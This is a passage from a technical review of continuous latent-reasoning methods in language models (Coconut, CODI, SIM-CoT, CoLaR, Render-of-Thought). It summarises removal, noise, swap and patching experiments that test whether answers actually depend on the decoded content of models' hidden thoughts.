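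Current thoughts are probably too large for this to force sharing. An expression such as 600×30/100 has three numbers and two operators. Choosing three numbers below 1,000 and two of four operators takes about 34 bits. A thought in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, and if each could hold a single reliable bit, there would be room for more than twenty copies. A smaller thought would also leave the shortcut open. When space is short, the model can give all of it to the text that the decoding loss demands and work out the answer from the question. (In the experiment with letters, by contrast, no loss rewarded the network for keeping the irrelevant information.)

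Keeping thoughts small can also improve the model's answers. When the FLaRe experiments enlarged the codes from 8 vectors to 32, the decoder reconstructed 99.4% of written solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but the model's answer accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The paper's explanation is that a more detailed code is harder to generate from the question alone. This is a reason not to judge thoughts by how well they decode, though it doesn't show whether the smaller codes were shared.

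The other reason to expect sharing is that it may be easier than computing a second copy. Once training has made 7 easy to read from a thought, the layers that produce the answer can read it too. Belinkov reviews some evidence for this. Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract from a model, the more the model's predictions tended to follow it. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues' phrase boundaries are a counterexample, so models use readable information only some of the time.

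In a chain of several steps, some reuse is likely because later equations need earlier results, like the 180 and 60 in the employee problem. But this only links one piece of decodable text to another. Each step could build on the last while the model gets its answer elsewhere. Sharing is a reasonable guess for problems the model cannot solve directly, but it has to be tested in each model.

### Why higher accuracy does not settle it

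SIM-CoT's gains do not show that the answers use the decoded steps, because a second training task can help the first without supplying any of its inputs. SIM-CoT trains a model on two losses, which Ruder (2017) counts as multi-task learning in *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) reports that adding seemingly unrelated tasks improved a network that interprets road scenes, and suggests that they acted as regularization, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

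The decoding loss could improve answers even when they ignore the thought, because it also trains the weights that process the question and produce the answer. Learning to encode "600×30/100 = 180" in a thought may improve how the model represents percentages everywhere, including when it computes the answer directly from the question.

Training can improve a model's answers without making them depend on the content of its thoughts. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, without a decoding loss, to choose chess moves after a series of continuous thoughts, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but replacing all the thoughts with one fixed vector made no measurable difference either before or after reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is mostly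 in the model's weights. A similar test of a decoding loss could train one model with it and one without it, disable the thoughts in both, and measure how much of the accuracy gain remains.

### Removal, noise and swap tests

To test whether an answer causally depends on the thoughts, researchers usually remove the thoughts, add noise to them, or swap them between questions. The table shows versions of these tests on the invented example. Each cell gives the number the decoder outputs, followed by the model's answer.

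| Change to the thought | Separate numbers for text and answer | One shared number | Answer computed from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 35 | 7, 35 | 7, 35 |
| Everything set to 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 35 |
| Swapped with the thought for (4+5)×5 | 9, 45 | 9, 45 | 9, 35 |
| Only the decoded number set to 9 | 9, 35 | 9, 45 | 9, 35 |

Wiping or swapping the whole thought exposes the shortcut, but the result is the same whether the decoder and the answer use separate numbers or share one, because the change affects both copies at once. Only editing the decoded number reveals the parallel summary.

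Removing a trained model's thoughts shows whether it can do without them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Coconut with GPT-2. Accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA. A model that stays accurate without its thoughts may still use them when it has them. In a variant of Coconut that mixed the training stages, removal raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. But when Aswal and colleagues ran this variant on one question and inserted its internal vectors from another question at the thought positions, the output moved strongly toward the other question's answer. The thoughts therefore influenced the variant's answers, though apparently they often made them worse.

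A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model may fail simply from unfamiliar input. In Kshirsagar's chess model before reinforcement learning, setting the thoughts to zeros cut legal moves from 48% to 1%. Deleting them did only mild damage, and replacing them with the fixed vector did none. Someone who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model depended heavily on the content of its thoughts.

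Adding noise to a thought measures how sensitive the answer is to a disturbance of a given size. The test can miss content that matters if the noise is too weak or if a thought's influence lies mostly in a few directions, as Aswal and colleagues found. Strong noise may change the answer even when the thought's content doesn't matter, because it may produce vectors unlike any the model has seen. Noise tests also don't predict what the new answer should be.

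**Swaps** are more natural because they use vectors the model itself produced, and they should lead to a new answer if the model relies on its thoughts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. For a Coconut version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it, while swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The latent thoughts had some effect, since swapping them changed 17.9% of the answers, but the changes did not lower overall accuracy. The model had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles, so it may have had little use for its thoughts on exam questions.

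Accuracy alone misses part of the effect of swapping one thought for another. A better measure is how often the model gives the answer that matches the inserted thought, as in FLaRe's tests with pairs of questions that differ in one number. If the model does give that answer, it is using something in the inserted thought, though this may not be what the decoder reads.

One way to test whether the answer depends on the decoded content is to find the smallest change to a thought that makes the decoder write 9 instead of 7, then check whether the answer changes to match. Zhang and colleagues made similar edits using a probe that detects harmful requests, changing vectors just enough for the probe to rate a request as harmless. On Llama 3, editing written reasoning produced the intended change in 50% of responses, while editing continuous thoughts did so in only 5%. On Qwen 2.5, the figures were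 11.9% and 9.6%, so the large gap does not hold across models.

Such edits can also mislead. The smallest change to a thought that alters its decoded text may work only because of a quirk in the decoder, and may move the thought in a direction in which ordinary thoughts never vary. The answer might then stay the same even if the model normally uses the decoded number.

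## How much can be read from thoughts trained without a decoding loss

Neither Coconut nor CODI trains thoughts to be readable, so both can be used to test how much of the reasoning can be read without a decoding loss. On arithmetic, quite a lot of it can be read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested both methods on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, read the thoughts through the output head, and concluded that current models "largely encode interpretable processes". If they are right, getting correct intermediate results from a decoder is not enough to show that its loss was worth adding.

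### Whether the models need their thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the thoughts affect the answer. Each of their models normally produces six thoughts. They inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five thoughts, and found the point after which more thoughts no longer changed the answer. On arithmetic, GPT-2 reached that point after 69% of its thoughts with Coconut, or about four of the six, and after 54% with CODI. Llama reached it sooner, after 23% with Coconut and 38% with CODI. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed at least 90% of their steps.

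On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, Coconut's answer was almost always fixed before the first thought, and CODI needed at most 4% of its thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each thought with the average thought for its position, which removes everything specific to the question. This changed ProsQA accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It lowered arithmetic accuracy by 25 to 32 points in three of the four models and by 5.8 points in the fourth, Llama with Coconut.

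Coconut still solves 98.0% of ProsQA puzzles, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers. But Coconut is also trained on the reference steps. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. GPT-2 trained this way with Coconut solved 94.2% of the puzzles both with and without continuous thoughts. The reference steps had improved the model during training, but using the thoughts to answer did not improve its accuracy.

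The thoughts also did little to improve arithmetic accuracy in these three-mode models. With Coconut, GPT-2 solved 22.1% of problems using thoughts and 22.4% without. With CODI, using thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points on GPT-2 and lowered it by 2.4 points on Llama. This is weaker evidence than the ProsQA result because GPT-2 reaches 33.1% with Coconut when trained only for latent reasoning, so the combined training may have produced poor latent reasoning.

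### Searching for the reference steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reference steps only on arithmetic, because the thoughts mattered only there. In one of their examples, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and the problem asks how long she spent solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference steps are 10×3 = 30, 5×8 = 40 and 30+40 = 70.

For GPT-2 with Coconut, the output head gives seven ranked lists of tokens, one for each of the six thoughts and one for the vector computed after them. In the first list, 3 and 10 rank second and third, behind a formatting symbol. The second list has 30 at the top, and the third has no useful numbers near the top. In the fourth, 5 and 8 rank second and third. The fifth has 40 at the top, the sixth has 30 again in second place, and the seventh has 70, the model's answer, at the top.

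A person can see the solution in these lists, but to check more than a thousand problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search. It starts from the answer and works back toward the first thought, using the top ten tokens in each list. For Carmen's problem, it looks for 30 and 40, the inputs to the last step, and then searches earlier lists for the numbers used to compute them. It counts the trace as found only if every number appears before the result it is used to compute. The search ignores operators because they rarely appear in the lists.

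In GPT-2 with Coconut, the search found the original reference trace for 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take inputs from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models scored between 65% and 71% with inputs from the question allowed, and between 8% and 17% without them.

The range of 65% to 93% mostly describes how often intermediate results are readable. On a two-step problem, the search only has to find one number in the thoughts, because the answer is already known to be correct and the remaining numbers can come from the question. Chance does not explain the results, because when Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five random traces of the same length from other problems, they found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time.

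Success drops on longer problems, from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for GPT-2 with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. The search method causes some of the misses. In a problem about three people's crabs, Coconut appears to add 36, 40 and 46 in one step, but every solution on the list first adds two of the numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

The search also found a correct trace for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. The reference steps are 5×8 = 40 and 100−40 = 60. GPT-2 with Coconut answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still counted the reference trace as found because 40 was in the thoughts and 60 was the sixth candidate for the answer. So a correct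 trace can be present in the lists even when the model followed a different one.

### Checking a step by editing the question

Unlike the backtracking search, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, does not require a known solution. It treats the highest-ranked whole number in each thought as the result of some step and lists the ways to calculate that number from earlier results, numbers in a preceding thought, and numbers in the question. To choose among them, it edits the question and checks whether the thought changes as each calculation predicts.

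In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The third thought of CODI on Llama reads 17. This could be 22−5, but 5+22−10 is also 17. When the 22 becomes 23, both formulas give 18, and the thought reads 18. When the 5 becomes 6, the first formula gives 16 and the second 18, and the thought reads 16. When the 10 becomes 20, the second formula gives 7, but the thought still reads 17. The correct formula passes all three tests, while the false one passes only the first. The method then adds the steps 22+17 = 39 and 39×10 = 390 to complete the trace.

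Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran forward chaining on 460 problems whose numbers are all distinct and fit in single tokens. For GPT-2 with Coconut, forward chaining verified a full trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% for two tests, and 67% for all three. The 67% is the most informative figure, because even the false formula for Ali's medals passed one test. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing trace is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. With Coconut on Llama, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower than on GPT-2.

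These tests are causal, but they cover only the link from the question to the thought. They show that the 17 comes from 22 and 5, but not that the answer comes from the 17, because the model can also use the edited question directly when it answers. In Ali's problem, changing the 5 to 6 correctly changes the thought to 16, so the answer should be (22+16)×10 = 380, but the model answers 400. It may have added the 16 incorrectly or not used it at all, and forward chaining can't distinguish these cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accordingly present their traces as plausible hypotheses.

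They also cite more direct evidence from Cywiński and colleagues, who studied CODI on three-step problems. The third and fifth thoughts held the first two intermediate results, and replacing internal vectors confirmed that the model needed those results to perform well. This is probably the best support for the favorable interpretation of unsupervised thoughts, though it covers only one method and one kind of problem.

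Similarity measures provide weaker support. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a case study of another latent reasoning model, CoLaR, whose thoughts on one problem had a high cosine similarity to the vectors of the reference tokens, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction. When a model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, measuring this similarity is equivalent to reading the thought through the output head. It shows which tokens a thought resembles, but not how the model uses the thought.

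### The same patterns in control models

If readable patterns show that a model reasons by passing thoughts forward, they should disappear in a model that cannot do so. Aswal and colleagues built such a model from GPT-2. Their pause model follows Coconut's training schedule and has the same number of thought positions, but each position receives a fixed, learned vector as input instead of the previous thought. The model can still compute at these positions because each one has access to the question and earlier positions through the model's layers.

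They compared it with Coconut, CODI and the mixed-stage version of Coconut, which draws its training examples from a different stage 30% of the time. For each model, they measured how often the tokens read from a thought position matched one of the reference results, and how removing the thoughts changed accuracy. The table gives the GPT-2 results in percent, with accuracy before and after removal.

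| Model | Positions matching a reference result | Arithmetic accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 98.0 → 97.8 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 42.1 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 96.0 → 91.8 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 80.0 → 80.0 |
| Pause model | 62.1 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 95.4 → 95.6 |

Readability is a poor guide to how much a model's performance depends on its thoughts. The pause model has the most readable positions, yet removing them lowers its arithmetic score by only 5 points. Coconut and its mixed-stage version are about equally readable, but removal lowers one model's score by 28 points and raises the other's by 8.

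Aswal and colleagues also examined a pattern in CODI that earlier work had interpreted as a scratchpad. In CODI's GPT-2 model, every other thought position matches a reference result at least 70% of the time, and the positions between them almost never do. A GPT-2 trained only on reasoning written as equations shows a weaker version of this alternation when forced to run with thought positions, and its match rate at first varies between about 52% and 7%. This model never learned to reason in vectors, so the alternation cannot be specific to CODI's training. An untrained GPT-2 had almost no matches.

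These controls show that a readable pattern does not establish feedback between thoughts. They do not refute Dilgren and Wiegreffe, because the pause model's positions may still hold real intermediate results that its layers computed from the question. Aswal and colleagues also counted individual numbers, so a position that repeats its neighbor's number scores as well as one that adds a new step. They did not run the backtracking search on the pause model, which would have been the direct comparison.

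The controls are stronger evidence against the claim that Coconut searches through several paths on ProsQA. Aswal and colleagues stopped the models after a given number of thoughts, had them continue with "Every", and compared the probabilities of the categories they might name next. With Coconut, the top candidate was correct in 64% of puzzles before any thoughts and in 93% after four. The pause model went from 65% to 97% without any feedback, so Coconut's improvement need not come from a search that narrows down to the right path. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the leading candidate in Coconut's early thoughts is already the model's final answer, which suggests an early decision more than a search. They note that small models trained from scratch do seem to search in parallel, so the conclusion applies to pretrained models that later learn latent reasoning.

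### Which parts of a thought affect the answer

To measure how much the thoughts influence the answer when they are present, Aswal and colleagues used patching: they saved internal vectors from a first question and inserted them while the model ran on a second one with a different answer. If $D$ is the divergence between the model's output and its output on the first question, the effect of the inserted vectors is

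$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}.$$

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the first question's output, and 0 means it does nothing. For GPT-2 with Coconut on arithmetic, inserting the vectors at all the thought positions reduced the average divergence from 10.2 to 3.2, an effect of about 0.69. Doing the same at all the question positions had an effect of about 0.52. The thoughts therefore had a large influence, even with the wrong question in the prompt. On ProsQA, patching the question positions had an effect of about 0.90, and patching the thought positions had almost none.

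Patching moves everything in a thought at once, so Aswal and colleagues then looked for the directions in the vector that matter. For each thought position, they computed, over many questions, the gradient of the answer loss with respect to the thought. They kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. For GPT-2 with Coconut, this set had about 127 of the 768 directions on arithmetic and about 12 on ProsQA.

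Deleting those 127 directions cut Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, nearly as much as removing the thoughts entirely. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at 34.6%. CODI needed only about 36 directions, and deleting them lowered its accuracy from 41.8% to 35.7%. On ProsQA, deletion had no effect on Coconut, but multiplying the content of its 12 directions by 50 changed 17% of the answers, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues take this to mean that influence is a matter of degree. But a fiftyfold increase is far outside the model's normal range, so the result is stronger evidence that the thoughts can affect answers than that they ordinarily do.

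Much of a thought could therefore hold readable text that has little effect on the answer. Aswal and colleagues did not determine what the influential directions encode, which they list as a limitation. Nobody in this comparison has checked whether the output head decodes its 30s and 40s from the same part of the vector that affects the answer.

The Llama results give some reason to doubt it. Coconut has the most readable thoughts of any Llama model Aswal and colleagues tested, with matches at 72.5% of positions. Removing the thoughts cuts arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, which suggests that the model depends heavily on them. But patching all of them only reduces the divergence from 8.5 to 6.8. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's copy of the same kind of model, replacing the thoughts with average ones lowers accuracy by only 5.8 points. Most of the damage from removal therefore probably comes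 from taking away positions the model was trained with, and relatively little from losing the thoughts' information about the question.

Zhang and colleagues drew the harsher conclusion that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders, because their swaps between exam questions changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in any of the four models they tested. But these models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, an easier relative of ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that thoughts are unnecessary on PrOntoQA. Every puzzle in it can be solved by repeatedly moving to the category with the most links leading out of it, and a model that uses such a rule would gain little from learning to use its thoughts. The swaps show that Coconut can produce unused thoughts in large models, but this result doesn't extend to the arithmetic models, where patching had a large effect.

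### How influence passes between thoughts

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether thoughts form a chain in which each step feeds the next, as they appear to when decoded into a list of equations. They set one thought to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer as read from each later thought. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

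In models with written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next one. In the latent models, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early thought straight to the last. The thoughts could still be a sequence of steps, because a step in correct reasoning doesn't always depend on the one before it. In the reference solution to Carmen's problem, the 30 minutes for crosswords isn't used to calculate the 40 minutes for sudokus, and both go directly into the total. Telling a shortcut from correct reasoning would require comparing the influence between thoughts on each problem with the dependencies in that problem's solution, but Li and colleagues averaged over problems.

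Individual thoughts also differ in importance. Zeroing a single thought changed 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers in several models, but usually less than 10% of answers to questions about everyday knowledge. The effect was often largest for thoughts in the middle of the sequence. A decoder that writes one equation per thought does not show these differences.

Li and colleagues also found that the method of reading a thought affects what it appears to contain. They took yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways when sampled repeatedly, and measured the support for each answer after every thought. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, one dominated from early on. When they read the thought through a separate prompt, both kept considerable support until the last step. A decoder is a third way of reading a thought, and its text could also make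 a question look settled when the vector still leaves it open.

### Responses to edited facts

On ProsQA, Coconut gives correct answers without needing its thoughts. To investigate how, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, changed a single link on the path to each puzzle's answer so that the other option became correct. A search program confirmed that the old answer was now unreachable and the other one reachable. They could edit 405 of the 500 test puzzles this way. Their measure, counterfactual responsiveness, is the share of originally correct answers that change to the new correct answer after the edit.

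GPT-2 with written reasoning scored 72.5% on this measure. Coconut scored 16.6% and CODI 3.8%, even though Coconut had the highest accuracy on the original puzzles. In a check on 345 puzzles, a late version of the model was right 96.8% of the time after edits that left the answer unchanged, but only 20.9% of the time after edits that changed it, so the edits did not simply confuse the models. Coconut evidently relies on some feature of the puzzle that usually accompanies the right answer and remains when the path is removed.

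Coconut was more responsive earlier in training. As thoughts replaced its second and third written steps, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Two more training runs showed the same fall at the third step. CODI, which is not trained in stages, was unresponsive from the beginning. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen Coconut improve steadily and missed that it had stopped following the path.

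Arithmetic again gave a different result, but only when the model had to produce the number itself. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same word problems and replaced the thoughts with noise at various points in training. As training went on, the noise changed fewer and fewer answers when the model chose between two given options, but more and more when it had to write the number. Two-option questions seem to make it easy for a model to learn to answer without using its thoughts, which is a reason to distrust tests of decoded reasoning that use only such questions.

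To test whether Coconut learns shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues trained it on questions accompanied by passages that hinted at the correct answer. Accuracy was close to 100% when the test passages hinted at the right answer, 13% when there were no hints, and nearly zero when the hints favored a wrong answer. Reliance on the hints jumped after the first pass through the data, when thoughts began to replace written steps. But by then the model had also been trained on the hints for longer, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a written-reasoning model on the same data for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that Coconut doesn't prevent shortcuts, but not whether it encourages them.

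### What a decoding loss has to add

On short arithmetic problems, the output head recovers most intermediate results from thoughts trained without a decoding loss. It does poorly on operators, complete equations and longer solutions, so a decoding loss can help there. A developer could measure how much of the improvement comes from the loss by fitting an equally strong decoder to the frozen thoughts of an ordinary Coconut or CODI model and comparing the two decoders on the same problems. Training a pause model with the same decoding loss would show whether the readable text depends on passing thoughts forward.

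Better decoded text does little to explain an answer that is already fixed before the model's first thought, as it is on ProsQA. A decoding loss would have to change when the answer is fixed, and some evidence suggests that supervising the steps can help. Jin and colleagues report that directly supervising each thought position made Coconut more responsive to edited facts in the later stages of training. However, Aswal and colleagues caution that making a model depend more on its thoughts does not show that the thoughts carry out faithful reasoning.

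The most direct comparison would be to edit a single number that can be read from a thought and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If answers follow such edits more often with a decoding loss than in ordinary Coconut or CODI, the loss has made the decoded text reflect the computation more closely.

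## What happens when supervised thoughts are corrupted or exchanged

Cui and colleagues ran a cruder version of that comparison. They added heavy noise to whole thoughts, rather than editing one number, and counted how many answers stayed correct. They compared the weakly supervised Coconut and CODI with two methods that give each thought a target: SIM-CoT, in the version built on CODI, and CoLaR. On arithmetic with Llama, the models with targets lost far more accuracy. Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision makes a model less likely to bypass its thoughts. Later experiments, which exchanged thoughts between questions, show that accuracy can also drop under noise for other reasons.

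### CoLaR: thoughts built from word vectors

CoLaR, short for "compressed latent reasoning", supervises thoughts without a separate decoder. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, divide the written reasoning into groups of $c$ consecutive tokens. The model learns to produce, as its next thought, a blend of the input vectors of the tokens in the next group:

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_c).$$

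Cui and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{c}$ rather than $c$, though they call this averaging. A true average of unrelated vectors has a smaller spread than the vectors do, so the model would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Tan and colleagues tried a plain average with groups of five, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 26.8% to 20.6%.

A small extra network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the thought, and the model draws the thought at random from that distribution. For grade-school problems the loss is

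$$L_{\text{latent}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - \bar e)^2\big] - \alpha\,H(\sigma),$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard random noise and $H(\sigma)$ is the entropy, which grows with $\sigma$. The first term pulls the thought toward its target and the second keeps some variety. Another loss trains the output head to predict one token, picked at random, from each group.

Because the targets are blends of word vectors, cosine similarity can recover tokens from a thought. In one example, 7 spoons cost $21 and the problem is to find the cost of 5. With groups of two, the seven thoughts decode to 21/7 = 3 and 5×3 = 15. This is a single case. Summing the vectors also discards their order, so a group holding "21", "/" and "7" has the same target as one holding "7", "/" and "21".

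### Noise a hundred times larger than the thoughts

Cui and colleagues let each model finish its thoughts, then added noise to them just before it answered. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every coordinate, so its length was about $100\sqrt{d}$ for a vector of $d$ numbers. That is roughly 2,770 for GPT-2, whose thoughts have an average length of 24.42, and 4,530 for the one-billion-parameter Llama, whose thoughts average 44.08. Practically nothing of the original vector is left. They also applied the same noise to written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the noise was added.

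| Method | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.97 → 20.61 | 34.09 → 3.79 | 99.40 → 99.40 | 97.80 → 89.00 |
| CODI | 55.57 → 27.45 | 43.59 → 8.87 | 100.00 → 99.60 | 80.80 → 80.80 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.03 → 10.08 | 42.23 → 7.05 | 100.00 → 97.60 | 80.60 → 75.60 |
| CoLaR | 25.23 → 3.32 | 18.44 → 2.84 | 98.20 → 60.92 | 77.52 → 46.80 |
| Written reasoning | 61.74 → 0.03 | 43.56 → 0.08 | 90.60 → 0.40 | 81.00 → 0.00 |

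CODI and SIM-CoT on Llama give the cleanest comparison because they start at nearly the same accuracy and differ mainly in the step loss. CODI keeps about half of its arithmetic accuracy, while SIM-CoT keeps less than a fifth. Coconut and CoLaR fit the same pattern, keeping 56% and 13% respectively.

The pattern disappears on GPT-2, where CODI and SIM-CoT end up less than two points apart and the weakly supervised Coconut keeps the smallest share (11%). This is probably because GPT-2 solves few of these problems without intermediate steps, so it has little to fall back on whether or not its thoughts have targets.

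Guessing would get about half of the ProsQA puzzles right, but GPT-2 got none right with noise in its written reasoning. The noise must have stopped the model from producing a usable answer, rather than just depriving it of information. Some of the collapse on GSM8K may have the same cause, but accuracy alone cannot show how much.

SIM-CoT on Llama still solves 97.6% of ProsQA puzzles when noise corrupts its continuous thoughts, so it can't need their content in this setting, however well they decode into text. CoLaR is the only latent method whose accuracy on ProsQA falls to about the level of guessing under noise.

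Cui and colleagues also found a way to make Coconut sensitive to noise on ProsQA without giving its thoughts targets. They mixed training stages, which had raised its arithmetic accuracy, and in the early stages trained the model to predict only the next step, not the later steps or the answer. The second change was meant to reduce direct pairings of question and answer. With both changes, GPT-2 scored 93.6% normally and 4.4% under noise. With either change alone, it stayed above 93% under noise. How often the answer appears in training may therefore matter as much as whether the thoughts have targets. However, 4.4% is again far below chance, so it must partly reflect broken output.

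### Running the models with fewer thoughts

Using fewer thoughts avoids the strange inputs that noise creates. Cui and colleagues varied the number of thoughts at test time and found that arithmetic accuracy generally rose with more of them. With none, CODI on Llama still solved around 30% of the problems, close to its 27.45% under noise. This agreement between two different disruptions is fairly convincing evidence that CODI can solve this share of problems straight from the question.

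On ProsQA, every method except CoLaR scored almost the same with any number of thoughts, including zero. Without thoughts, CoLaR's score fell to nearly zero on arithmetic and to about 50% on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues think this shows that strict supervision forces the model's thoughts to contain meaningful information. But CoLaR normally stops on its own, and the researchers had to insert the marker that triggers the answer, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop.

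They also looked at attention weights, which determine how much each earlier position contributes to the next token. In one ProsQA puzzle, Coconut's answer drew mainly on words in the question, while in one GSM8K problem it drew mainly on the thoughts. These two examples agree with the other tests but add little evidence.

### Supervision and the spread of answers

According to Cui and colleagues, stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but makes the thoughts less able to hold several candidate solutions. They first measured this ability in Coconut, using the GPT-2 version trained on mixed stages. The model took one or more latent steps and wrote the rest as text, and they sampled 100 continuations for each question. After one latent step, the model wrote an average of 18.75 different next steps, compared with 3.68 after one written step.

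Most of the extra candidates were of little use. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 82.34% of questions, compared with 62.17% for written reasoning, but the most common answer was right about equally often (44.20% and 44.12%). As the model took more latent steps in place of written ones, the number of different final answers fell from 28.35 to 15.84. Cui and colleagues point out that this number should rise if a search keeps all its branches open.

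The evidence for a trade-off across methods is weak and comes largely from CoLaR on GPT-2, the least accurate model in the comparison. On GPT-2, CoLaR produced only 3.21 different answers per question, by far the fewest, but on Llama it produced 7.63, more than either CODI or SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's answers were no less varied than CODI's, and only the comparison between those two isolates the effect of a decoding loss.

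### Render-of-Thought: any question's thoughts will do

*Render-of-Thought* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a noise test can be badly misleading. The method draws the written reasoning as a one-line image, which the frozen vision encoder of a vision-language model turns into a left-to-right sequence of vectors. These vectors are the targets for the continuous thoughts.

In the first stage of training, the language model stays frozen while a small network learns to map the model's hidden vectors onto the image vectors. The loss combines the squared distance to the image vectors with the usual answer loss. In the second stage, the small network is frozen and the language model learns from the answer loss alone, so the loss no longer penalizes thoughts for their distance from the image vectors. With 32 thoughts, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model solved 37.8% of GSM8K problems,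 compared with 26.2% when trained to answer directly and 81.2% with written reasoning.

In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who did not develop SIM-CoT, tested the released model on 300 of these problems and measured an accuracy of 0.43. Accuracy fell to 0.01 when they deleted the thoughts or replaced them with random vectors of the same length. Judged by the noise test, this model depends almost completely on its thoughts.

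When the model was given the thoughts from a different problem, its accuracy was 0.42, and 98% of its individual answers stayed the same. With one constant sequence of thoughts for every problem, accuracy was 0.43. So the model needs something in those 32 positions that looks like its usual thoughts, but it makes almost no difference which problem they came from.

The test with fewer thoughts is misleading here too. Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 1.89% with 8 thoughts, 11.4% with 16 and 37.8% with 32. Replacing the thoughts with a constant works equally well, so this increase doesn't show that the model needs a long chain of steps to reach its answer. The same doubt applies to CoLaR's collapse without thoughts.

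Wang and colleagues had noticed that the thoughts become almost identical after a certain position. They suggest that the first few thoughts encode the core of the reasoning and the rest maintain context. The swap is evidence against this, because it replaced the first few thoughts too. A text decoder also recovered only 1% of the reference steps from the thoughts, but this is weaker evidence because the decoder was built for the features of a different vision encoder.

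### Readable codes that the answer bypasses

Wei, Jiang and colleagues found the opposite failure in the discrete system from *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*. This system also starts from images of the written reasoning, but it sorts their features into a vocabulary of 10,000 codes, which the model learns to predict like words. A text decoder helps shape this vocabulary. When the language model later learns to reason in codes, the decoder keeps training alongside it, but the decoder's loss no longer updates the language model.

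The CALR experiments used a reproduction of the supervised version. It solved 53% of the problems with its own codes, 53% with codes from another problem, 53% with constant ones, 52% with random ones and 51% with none. Removing the question at the answering stage cut accuracy to 1%. Yet the decoder recovered 53% of the reference steps from the codes, compared with 13% when scored against a different problem. This is about as pure a case of a parallel summary as one could ask for. (The codes are not continuous thoughts, but nothing in the failure seems to depend on that.)

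Without its codes, the model still did far better than the 26.2% that the same base model reaches when trained to answer directly. Learning to write the codes seems to have improved the model's weights, even though it barely uses the codes when it answers. At least in the supervised version, the decoded solutions do not produce the answer, although *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* presents sensible decoded solutions as evidence that the codes reveal the model's reasoning.

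The full system adds reinforcement learning, which raises its reported accuracy from 48.0% to 63.3%. Nobody has run these swaps on that version. Part of its reward depends on whether a frozen copy of the model, given the question and the decoded text, gets the right answer. This favors text compatible with a correct answer, but it doesn't test whether the model's own answer uses the codes.

### CALR: a reader that never sees the question

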